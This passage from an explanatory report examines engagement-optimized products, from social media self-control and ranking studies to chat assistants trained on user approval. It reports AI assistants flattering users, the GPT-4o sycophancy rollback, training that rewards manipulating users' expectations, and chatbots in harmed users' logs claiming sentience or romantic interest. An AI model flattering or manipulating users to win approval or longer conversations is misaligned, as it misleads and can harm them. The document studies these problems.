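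"The Welfare Effects of Social Media" reports an experiment in which people were paid to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. An index of their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. After the experiment, they used Facebook less and valued it less. The paper concludes that the usual ways of calculating consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, may overstate Facebook's benefits.

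A deactivation study published in 2025 found a smaller improvement of about 0.05 standard deviations from an additional five weeks without Facebook or Instagram. Both results point towards mild overuse, but they are too small to suggest that most users would be much happier without these services. The well-being index also leaves out the harm of losing news knowledge.

### How much use people would rather avoid

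In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran a more direct test of self-control, described in *Digital addiction* (2026). They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and recorded their screen time with an app on their Android phones. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some participants could set optional daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. The limits were used by 89% of them, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for a limit, since they could stop using the app without one.

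Another randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, so about a fifth of the reduction had lasted. This is evidence of habit formation, in which using something now makes a person more likely to use it later.

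The researchers put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. This figure depends on the model's assumptions more than the 16% does, because it requires estimating what people would do with no self-control problems. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

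The sample was not representative of American adults, and reweighting it to match them raised the estimate. But the surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated goals, and the researchers expect the feature would have had a smaller effect without that guidance. They ran the study early in the pandemic and before short videos had spread across most of these apps.

Habit formation is a problem for anyone who uses retention as the long-run outcome. A change that tempts people to stay longer today can also bring them back next month, so running the test for longer would make the change look better. Habits aren't always harmful, since people also return to things they have learned to use well, but a retention figure doesn't distinguish these habits from harmful ones. In the original paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also found signs that people pay little attention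 to how habits form and are partly unaware of their self-control problems. In the two-selves model, the reflective self foresees the wasted time and stays away, but real users may keep coming back for longer than the model predicts.

### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

Someone with perfect self-control can still return to a service that makes them worse off, if all their friends are there. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) studied this with more than 1,000 American college students. Each student was asked how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, under three conditions. Real payments could depend on the answers, so students had a reason to answer truthfully. The averages below are for students who used each app.

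| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student, after the researchers ask all other participants at the university to leave for money | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| The student and all other participants together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

By the usual measure, in the top row, TikTok is worth $55 a month to its average user. But that measure compares using TikTok with being left out while everyone else uses it. If a campus without TikTok is set at zero, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24, and being the only student without it is worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. Each student therefore sensibly uses TikTok, even though the average student would prefer a campus without it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

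About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave the platform. The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps to check whether students disliked technology or the companies behind it. The students placed a positive value on the map apps even when the alternative was for everyone to give them up.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Only 57% of the people who started the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who started the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may like these apps less than other students do. The group deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two thirds of the students at a university, which participants in the Instagram study thought was about 45% likely. Their doubt probably made the measured effect smaller, since those who thought it more likely put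 a more negative value on the app.

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that, when asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the app. Among users who wished that everyone would leave, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok named.

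An ordinary A/B test can't detect a trap like this, because it changes the product for some users while their friends keep the old version. A change that makes the trap worse may even score well in the test. For example, an alert about what friends have posted can raise retention by making it more painful to stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues point to the green bubbles that iPhones use for messages from Android phones, which may sell iPhones by attaching a stigma to not owning one.

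### Twitter's ranking and what its users said they wanted

The studies above concern whether people want to use a service less. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) instead examines whether the ranking shows people what they want to see while they are on the service. The study compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One contained the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking algorithm, which predicted actions such as replies and retweets. The other contained the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see more like them.

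Overall, people liked tweets in the ranked feed slightly better than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked political tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations). Across the whole ranked feed, tweets were more hostile to the other political side (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about it (0.17). Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the service, so time spent did not track users' stated preferences for political content.

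The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It was less angry and made people happier, but most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers saw fewer tweets from their political opponents. Milli and colleagues could largely avoid this by favouring less hostile tweets when a person had rated several equally. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them from the engagement ranking, so a platform with thousands of candidates might get better results.

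### Changing real feeds for six months

Milli and colleagues took a snapshot of each feed without changing what anyone saw afterwards. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) instead used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter). They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five new rankings, from September 2024 to February 2025. One ranking promoted posts that showed curiosity and compassion and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from trustworthy sources across the political spectrum.

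| Outcome | Average effect of the five rankings |
|---|---|
| Hostility between political sides | Down 0.027 standard deviations |
| Self-reported experience on social media | Worse by 0.038 standard deviations |
| Well-being | No detectable effect |
| Active time on Facebook | Down 0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | Down 0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | Up 0.32 minutes a day |

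A platform could approve or reject these changes depending on which row it chose as its goal. The results for X also suggest that its normal ranking did not maximize even time spent, so a change that reduces hostility need not reduce engagement. The ranking that demoted insults reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening users' reported experience. Adding news reduced hostility by about as much but made people's experience worse, perhaps because news is often unpleasant or because it displaced posts they valued.

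The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones, so the same rankings might have larger effects if a platform adopted them everywhere. The experiment also could not measure how writers would respond if calmer posts reached more people.

### Other signals a platform can use

Platforms can add several kinds of information to engagement. Cunningham and colleagues describe what the companies at their workshop had learned about each.

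The most direct measure is a survey question about a single item, such as whether a post was worth the person's time. Few people see such a question and fewer answer it, so platforms train a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would have said. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys this way. One reported a typical correlation of only 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Given two random posts, a prediction this weak picks the one the person would rate higher about 56% of the time. It is more useful when there are many posts to choose from. If ratings follow a normal distribution, posts in the top 1% of predictions would have actual ratings averaging about half a standard deviation above the mean.

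In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

Quality ratings score an item regardless of who is looking at it. Google pays people to rate search results against written guidelines, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Workshop participants generally believed that ranking by quality raises retention in the long run, as it seems to have done in the Facebook and YouTube experiments described earlier. However, higher quality often goes with lower engagement, so a short test can make ranking by quality look like a mistake. Someone also has to decide what counts as quality, and a score that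 is the same for everyone can't reflect that one person may want a silly video after work.

User controls, such as a button to see less of something, let people state their preferences. On most platforms, only a few percent of people use them, although one platform raised participation as much as tenfold by making them easier to find. When Instagram let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Because the default had such a large effect, it is hard to infer users' preferences from either figure.

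Controls can still help people who never use them if the platform learns from those who do. Facebook trained a model on clicks of the "X" that removes a post. Ranking with this model raised the share of posts that people called worth their time by 3.3% and cut inflammatory viral content by 8–10%. But people also report or hide posts to harm accounts they dislike, so some platforms limit how much each person's feedback counts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that spares people from judging posts one by one by re-ranking their Twitter feed with weights from a one-time questionnaire about their values.

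Platforms could also measure well-being directly, but ranking changes rarely move it by more than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the sample-size formula from the first section, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300 answers per group, and detecting an effect of 0.01 takes 157,000. If one user in a hundred answers, the second test would have to survey 15.7 million users per group. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to study a major change that favoured posts from friends and family. It found no difference in well-being between users who had the change and users who were kept without it for six months. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey would probably have detected an effect of 0.02, so any average effect was very small.

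Changes to a platform shift answers to narrow questions more readily than answers to broad ones about well-being. Workshop participants said that a platform can reduce unwanted contact from strangers but can rarely make teenagers measurably happier. In an Instagram study, hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being.

### Whether to believe what people say

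When asked what they want, people may describe the preferences they would like to have. Someone can sincerely ask for more documentaries and never watch one. Answers also depend on how a question is worded. Workshop participants often got different answers when they asked whether people liked a post than when they asked whether it was good for the world. A company can try several wordings until one supports a decision it has already made. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

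The phone experiment is less open to this objection, because participants gave up money and access to their apps to use them less. The students in the TikTok study also had money at stake. But a decision made in advance, even one that requires giving something up, does not settle whether the reflective or the impulsive self's preferences are the person's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's are, which no usage data could confirm. In their example, each of the three unwanted items lowers the reflective self's utility by one unit. If the impulsive self gained more than one unit of pleasure from each, and that pleasure counted in full, the longer visit would be better for the person overall.

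Low response rates cause a different problem. Suppose 10% of users love a change and all of them answer the survey, while 90% mildly dislike it and only 5% of them answer. About 69% of the answers will be favourable. A company can correct for this only if it knows how the people who answer differ from the rest. Engagement data have a similar bias because a small share of users often produces most of the clicks and comments. Surveys at least let the company choose at random whom to ask.

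### Whether small effects justify a change

Even if the measurements are right, the average gains in well-being are small. In the phone experiment, paying people to use their phones less improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration. The effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not significant. People can also overuse a platform and still be glad to have it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year in total, and cite estimates that individual platforms provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus.

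These surplus estimates, however, assume that other people's use stays the same, and the TikTok results show that this assumption can make a loss look like a gain. The experiments were also short. In addition, an average can hide a large effect on a few people. An average gain of 0.05 standard deviations could mean a gain of 0.5 for one user in ten and nothing for the rest. Videos about dieting, for example, may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

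That variation is a reason not to impose the same restriction on everyone. About 42% of participants in the phone study did not want to change their phone use, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. A platform could ask people how long they want to spend and offer a daily limit based on the answer. The limit would help those who want to cut back, and the rest could decline it.

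## Chat assistants trained and tested on user approval

Users of chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can mark any answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, so developers collect opinions all the time, without the surveys a social network needs to learn what users think of a post. OpenAI has used these ratings to train its models and to decide which ones to release. A rating reflects what someone thinks of an answer more closely than a click does, but people usually give it before acting on the answer.

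### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it to write answers that people prefer. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that raters compare answers to the same request, and that training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

Training involves far more answers than people could rate, so developers usually build a second program, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. In the standard version, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

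1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 73% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, for example, the reward model should score A 1 point higher. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common.

This process can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose the model can write a plain or a flattering version of an equally useful answer, and 55% of raters prefer the flattering one. The flattering version then scores 0.2 higher. Developers usually penalise the model, with strength β, for moving too far from its original behaviour. Under that penalty, the odds of flattery in the best-scoring assistant are e^(0.2/β) times the original odds. If the original model wrote both versions equally often, the trained one flatters 73% of the time when β is 0.2 and 98% of the time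 when β is 0.05.

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean unjustified agreement or flattery. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) traces it at least partly to preference data that reward agreeable answers. Sycophancy is more common on some subjects than others. Anthropic studied how people ask its assistant, Claude, for personal guidance. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions.

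### What a rating at the end of an answer misses

Suppose someone asks a shopping assistant for headphones to use on flights. The assistant recommends a cheap pair without mentioning that it lacks noise cancelling. The customer rates the answer 5 out of 5, but would give it a 1 after the first flight. If the assistant had been more honest and explained that noise cancelling costs $40 more, the customer might have rated the answer 3 at first and 4 after the flight. Training on the first ratings therefore favours the misleading answer, although training on the later ones would favour the honest answer.

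The first rating depends on how well the customer expects the purchase to turn out. An assistant can raise it by giving better advice or by making the customer too optimistic. *RLHS* (2025) argues that training on immediate satisfaction therefore rewards manipulating users' predictions. Collecting more of these ratings would not help, because customers would still give them before knowing how the purchase turned out.

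Harm can also build up over many answers that are each reasonable. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fair reply the first time. Repeating it for weeks can delay the user from looking honestly at the relationship, even though no single reply would get a bad rating.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

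OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already trained its models on a mixture of signals, such as whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them.

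Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model generally looked good. In small A/B tests, where the company looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, people also seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not been looking specifically for sycophancy, and no evaluation required for release measured it. OpenAI chose to follow the favourable results over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

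By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak check on the training because both relied on user approval. If users give more thumbs-up to flattering answers, training on those ratings produces more flattery, and a test that uses the same ratings will show this as an improvement. Bing's team would have had the same problem if it had trained its search engine to increase queries per user and then judged the result by the same metric.

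### Which parts of the explanation are established

OpenAI is a first-hand source for what it changed, what its tests found and why it launched the update, but its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is less certain. In the second account, OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. The company believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and thought user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

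In its first account, OpenAI stated more confidently that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that GPT-4o had become disingenuous as a result. Outsiders have often repeated the later explanation without its qualifications. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, for example, quotes the sentence about the weakened signal but leaves out the words "we believe".

The explanation is plausible, because small changes to a mixture of rewards can together have a sudden effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. The total reward puts weight w on approval and 1 − w on the primary signal.

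| Weight on approval (w) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Suppose three separate changes each add 0.1 to the weight on approval. The honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one after any single change, but lower after all three, so engineers who tested each change alone would find nothing wrong.

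OpenAI could confirm that something like this happened by retraining the model without the thumbs reward, then without each of the other changes, and comparing the results. Neither account includes such a comparison or figures for how much sycophancy increased.

The promised remedies do not depend on knowing the exact cause. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give expert testers' impressions more weight, and let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. Sycophancy thus became a guardrail, but unlike other guardrails, it could be triggered by a tester's judgement alone. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

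### Return visits as a measure of usefulness

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It also looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, and it expected people who benefited to keep subscribing. In the same statement, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

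Whether people have done what they came for and whether they return are better measures than time spent, for much the same reason that Bing preferred sessions per user to queries per user. But OpenAI did not explain how it determines whether people have done what they came for. That is fairly easy when someone asks for working code, but much harder when someone asks whether to leave a partner. Return visits are easy to count in both cases, so OpenAI could end up relying on them more for personal questions, where they are least informative.

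As on social media, people may return to a chatbot for reasons other than benefit. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month study of 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. The study included interviews, focus groups and, for eight participants, a four-week diary. Many valued the immediate, non-judgmental help, but they also described dependency and one-sided validation. Some kept using the chatbots despite these worries because therapy was too expensive or they did not want to burden their friends.

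The study shows that a regular user's alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all, rather than better help, though it is too small to show how common this is. If therapy became cheaper, the same person might use ChatGPT less, and a team tracking return visits would count that as a loss.

OpenAI restated its aims in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), an article about its public guidelines for how its models should behave. The guidelines commit the company to optimizing responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This rules out keeping people in conversation for its own sake, but someone still has to decide which time is beneficial.

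### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

Experiments can test whether people's immediate ratings agree with how they feel later. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. In the longest, which lasted three weeks, 1,364 American adults either discussed personal problems with an assistant or were in a control group without one. Those with an assistant had four conversations a week about situations chosen because uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

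All the assistants used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, with different instructions. The sycophantic assistant supported the user's views, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and a third challenged the user. The figures below compare the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one.

| Outcome over three weeks | Sycophantic compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the assistant | Higher, and rising faster |
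| Helpfulness of the conversation, and mood after it | Higher |
| Preference for close friends and family over the assistant as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference |
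| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference |

A company that judged the two assistants by ratings after each conversation would choose the sycophantic one, while a company that also asked people about their social lives, and gave their answers enough weight, would choose the neutral one. This is the same problem as with the headphones, except that here the early and late questions are also about different things.

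Another of the studies suggests that the market would favour the sycophantic assistant too. In it, 500 people each had a short conversation with all three assistants, unlabelled, and chose which to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

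The researchers assigned the assistants at random, so the difference in social satisfaction is good evidence that the style of the answers had an effect. The effect is small, at 0.2 standard deviations, and Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome. Three of the four main outcomes, including humility and feeling understood by others, showed no clear effect. People spent as much time with others as before, so the change was in how they felt about their relationships.

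The reason for the effect is less certain. In the researchers' analysis, satisfaction fell because the assistant came close to making people feel as understood as their friends and family did. But they randomized only the assistant, not how understood people felt, so something else might explain both that feeling and the fall in satisfaction. They tested one alternative explanation in a further experiment with 1,099 people and found that a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more.

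The study also cannot show whether using an assistant is better or worse for social satisfaction than using none, because the control group did not take the weekly surveys that asked about it. The study paid participants to have a fixed number of conversations on difficult topics, so the effect might be smaller for someone who mostly asks about recipes, or larger for someone who confides in a chatbot every night for a year.

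*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* describes an experiment that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. In it, an assistant that fully affirmed people's views made them less willing to repair real relationships and increased their trust in the assistant. If that trust brings people back, judging assistants by return visits would favour the one that does more harm.

Companies could run this kind of test themselves. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 390 answers per group. Even if the effect in ordinary use were only 0.05 standard deviations, detecting it would take 6,300 answers per group, which a service with hundreds of millions of users could easily collect.

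### Which messages come before long conversations

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had been psychologically harmed by using chatbots. Every log contained signs of delusional thinking. A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories, and its labels matched the researchers' majority judgement in 78% of a sample they checked. It labelled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic.

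The researchers also found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a message in which the chatbot presented itself as sentient, it was more than 50% longer. If such messages are what keeps people talking, a system trained to prolong conversations might learn to produce them.

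The logs do not establish that these topics promote heavy use. Moore and colleagues accept that the topics could instead result from it. For example, people could become attached because they have already talked for a long time.

The method makes it especially hard to tell whether affection prolongs conversations or long conversations lead to affection. It compares messages at the same relative position in a conversation, such as the halfway point, where 10 messages remain in a 20-message conversation and 100 remain in a 200-message one. At a given relative position, having more messages remaining therefore just means that the conversation is longer. If people and chatbots express affection only after a hundred messages, every affectionate message will be in a long conversation, even if affection has no effect on length.

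The sample also includes only people who had been harmed, so it can't show how often such conversations happen or whether unharmed people received similar messages. A company could get better evidence by randomly giving some users a version that never expresses romantic interest or claims to be sentient, then comparing them with other users on conversation length and on how they are doing some weeks later.

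The logs are still a strong argument against using conversation length as an objective. Some participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months, so by that measure they would be among a chatbot's most successful users.

### Feedback after the consequences

Collecting ratings later can improve them. *RLHS* proposes hindsight simulation, in which a real or simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, such as buying a product. A second model then simulates the outcome, for example whether the product has the feature the user wanted. The rater sees this outcome before judging the conversation, so the misleading answer about headphones would get its rating of 1 during training rather than after the customer's flight.

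Basing the rating on a simulated outcome removes much of the reward for making people too optimistic, because the rating no longer depends on what the user expects. It also avoids the wait for a real outcome. But the simulated outcome is a forecast, and training can exploit its errors, as recommenders exploit errors in predicted listening. Simulating whether headphones cancel noise requires only the product's specifications, while simulating what happens after someone follows advice to confront a parent requires a good model of the family. If the simulator assumes that confrontations usually end well, the assistant will learn to recommend them.

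A company can reduce this risk by checking simulated outcomes against real ones. It could ask a random sample of users two weeks later how a decision turned out, then compare their reports with the simulator's predictions. This would test the simulator's average accuracy, but not its accuracy on the unusual responses that training might lead the assistant to give.

### A mode trained for long-term well-being

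Anderson and colleagues argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in to this mode and could also choose the assistant's role: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks through problems with them, or a coach that challenges them. The ordinary mode would remain for tasks such as coding and summarizing, whose results users can judge immediately.

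They suggest three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to see another person's point of view. The second uses a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out, much like a surrogate index. The third compares whole conversations by their later results, such as whether people regretted what they did.

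The second option is safer if the forecast only helps to assign credit to individual replies. In a technique called potential-based shaping, the assistant receives the change in the forecast after each reply, in addition to a reward for the real outcome. Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 after one reply, falls to 0.4 after the next, and is set to zero when the conversation ends. The extra rewards are +0.2, −0.3 and −0.4, which add up to −0.5. Any other conversation with the same starting forecast would get the same total, so the forecast indicates which replies helped without changing which conversation earns the most. A bad forecast would slow the training but would not give it a wrong goal. The company still has to observe real outcomes and decide which ones count.

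Critics may object that such outcomes are too hard to measure, because few people answer follow-up surveys, many other events affect their lives, and asking about their marriages and finances weeks later threatens their privacy. Anderson and colleagues reply that follow-ups should be voluntary and collect as little data as possible. They add that assistants are now trained on approval and engagement instead, and that this training also affects people's lives without anyone checking how.

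With a few thousand follow-ups, a company can compare two versions of an assistant, as in the calculation above. But a training algorithm can't use them to identify which individual replies were good, just as it can't use retention to identify which recommended video was good. Late outcomes are therefore more practical at first for deciding whether to release a model than for training it.

The choice of outcome also matters, because an assistant's style may affect general well-being as little as changes in a feed's ranking do. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional well-being between their three assistants, and Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it. Questions about regret or satisfaction with a relationship are more likely to reveal a difference.

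Paternalism is a deeper objection. An assistant that pushes back for someone's own good has to act on a view of what is good, and people may find it moralizing or coercive. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, the assistant would briefly explain any disagreement in terms of the user's own goals, and users could overrule the assistant. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people.

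One drawback of relying on choice is that the people who most need a challenge may be the least likely to ask for one. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude from their choice experiment that offering different styles is unlikely to be enough. But their participants compared unlabelled assistants after only three exchanges with each. People who choose a coach in advance, knowing what it is for, may decide differently, just as the reflective self in the two-selves model makes plans that the impulsive self would not. A trial with labelled modes could test this, but it would need to record how many people switch back once the coach disagrees with them.

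A company could also leave the training unchanged and add features such as break reminders or a menu of personalities. Anderson and colleagues doubt this would last, because a model trained for approval would keep undermining those features.

### What OpenAI's guidelines say about longer-term interests

OpenAI's guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. The October version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), aimed to give users as much autonomy as was safe and, to avoid paternalism, made most instructions easy to override.

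A revision in October 2026 addresses the conflict between immediate and later interests more directly. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the guidelines now follow five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The new text, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that risks "paternalism or worse" by privately deciding what someone "really" wants.

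It proposes that the model help people reflect and then leave the decision to them. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. Mowshowitz considers the revised guidelines similar in philosophy and practice to the old ones, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases.

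The new text's effect on ChatGPT depends on the rewards used in training. If people tend to give a thumbs-down when an assistant questions their angry email, a reward based on thumbs will discourage the behaviour that the guidelines request. In its March 2026 article, OpenAI described the guidelines as a target that its models did not yet fully meet, and said that they do not describe every detail of how it produces the behaviour it wants. It also released test scenarios to measure how well models follow the guidelines. Such tests can check whether a model mentions that the user may regret sending the email, but finding out whether the user was glad to have been asked requires a follow-up.

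## What economists contribute, and who sets the objective

In a 2019 chapter that asked which early measures track long-term goals, Athey predicted that economists would help define objectives and build measures of success. She also predicted that they would take a renewed interest in incentives that offset the short-term thinking short experiments encourage. Economists have since built several such measures of success, but they have published much less about how to reward the teams that use them.

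### What economists do in technology firms

Technology firms have hired many economists. Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda (2026), in *Expanding Opportunities*, traced the first jobs of 11,042 people who left leading American economics PhD programmes between 1998 and 2022. The share who went into technology rose from 1.3% in 2010 to 12% by 2022. Amazon hired more than 42% of this group, so its practices make up much of the record of economists' work in the industry.

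*Economists (and Economics) in Tech Companies*, a 2019 article by Athey and Michael Luca, credits economists with skill in interpreting data, designing markets and incentives, and understanding how competing firms behave. According to Amazon Science's *TEC*, companies such as Yahoo, eBay and Microsoft had put a handful of economists in research labs to write academic papers, whereas Amazon placed them inside its businesses. An economist inside a business can change the measures a team uses, but may find it awkward to report that a colleague's launch failed. Amazon also has a central economics team for its entertainment businesses. Amazon Science says that the team's specialities include measuring long-term value, and that it is independent of any single business so that it can be objective.

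Job advertisements give some idea of the problems economists work on. In one on Amazon Science's *Economics* page, Amazon asks for metrics to guide Prime Video when "business and customer outcomes do not align". Another, *Sr. Economist, Pricing Science*, says that most pricing teams fall back on short-run metrics because rigorous measurement of long-run outcomes is "an unsolved problem". Advertisements don't show what a firm's economists have achieved, but this one suggests that even Amazon, the largest employer of tech economists, still lacks a reliable way to measure the long-run outcomes of pricing.

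### Which ideas came from economics

Much of the method came from outside economics. Statisticians developed randomized experiments and power calculations, and Prentice, a biostatistician, wrote the strict definition of a surrogate. Computer scientists and engineers built the recommenders and most of the systems that test them. Psychologists developed the scales that measure well-being and did much of the research on impulse and self-control.

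Economists brought a concern with identification, the question of whether even unlimited data could reveal a causal effect. Athey argues that machine learning adds little to answering this question, though it helps a great deal with estimation when there are many variables. Engineers can check a prediction against outcomes kept out of the training data, but they usually have no known causal effect to check an estimate against. Pandora's past data, for example, gave the wrong sign for the effect on subscriptions, and adding more listeners of the same kind would only have made the wrong estimate more precise. Statisticians also study identification, and they invented the potential-outcomes notation, Y(1) and Y(0), that defines the surrogate index's target.

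Designing incentives and measuring welfare are more distinctively economic work. Economists use the multitask model to explain how an accurate measure can be a bad target, a problem that no test of predictive accuracy would reveal. They also asked students to put a price on everyone leaving TikTok and found that the platform caused a loss, although the usual valuation showed a gain.

### Slow outcomes attract less research

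A reliable early measure can affect which projects people start, as well as which ones they approve. The best evidence comes from medicine, where *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compared research on cancers with different survival rates. A cancer trial usually has to show that patients live longer, so it takes more time when most patients survive for years anyway. A private firm paid for a 3-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while an 18-year trial for the early-stage disease received funding from the US National Cancer Institute.

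Budish and colleagues counted the clinical trials between 1973 and 2011 for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, with a five-year survival rate of about 10%, had nearly 12,000 trials. Localized cancers, with a rate of about 70%, had just over 6,000, and cancer prevention had about 500. Across the 201 combinations, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

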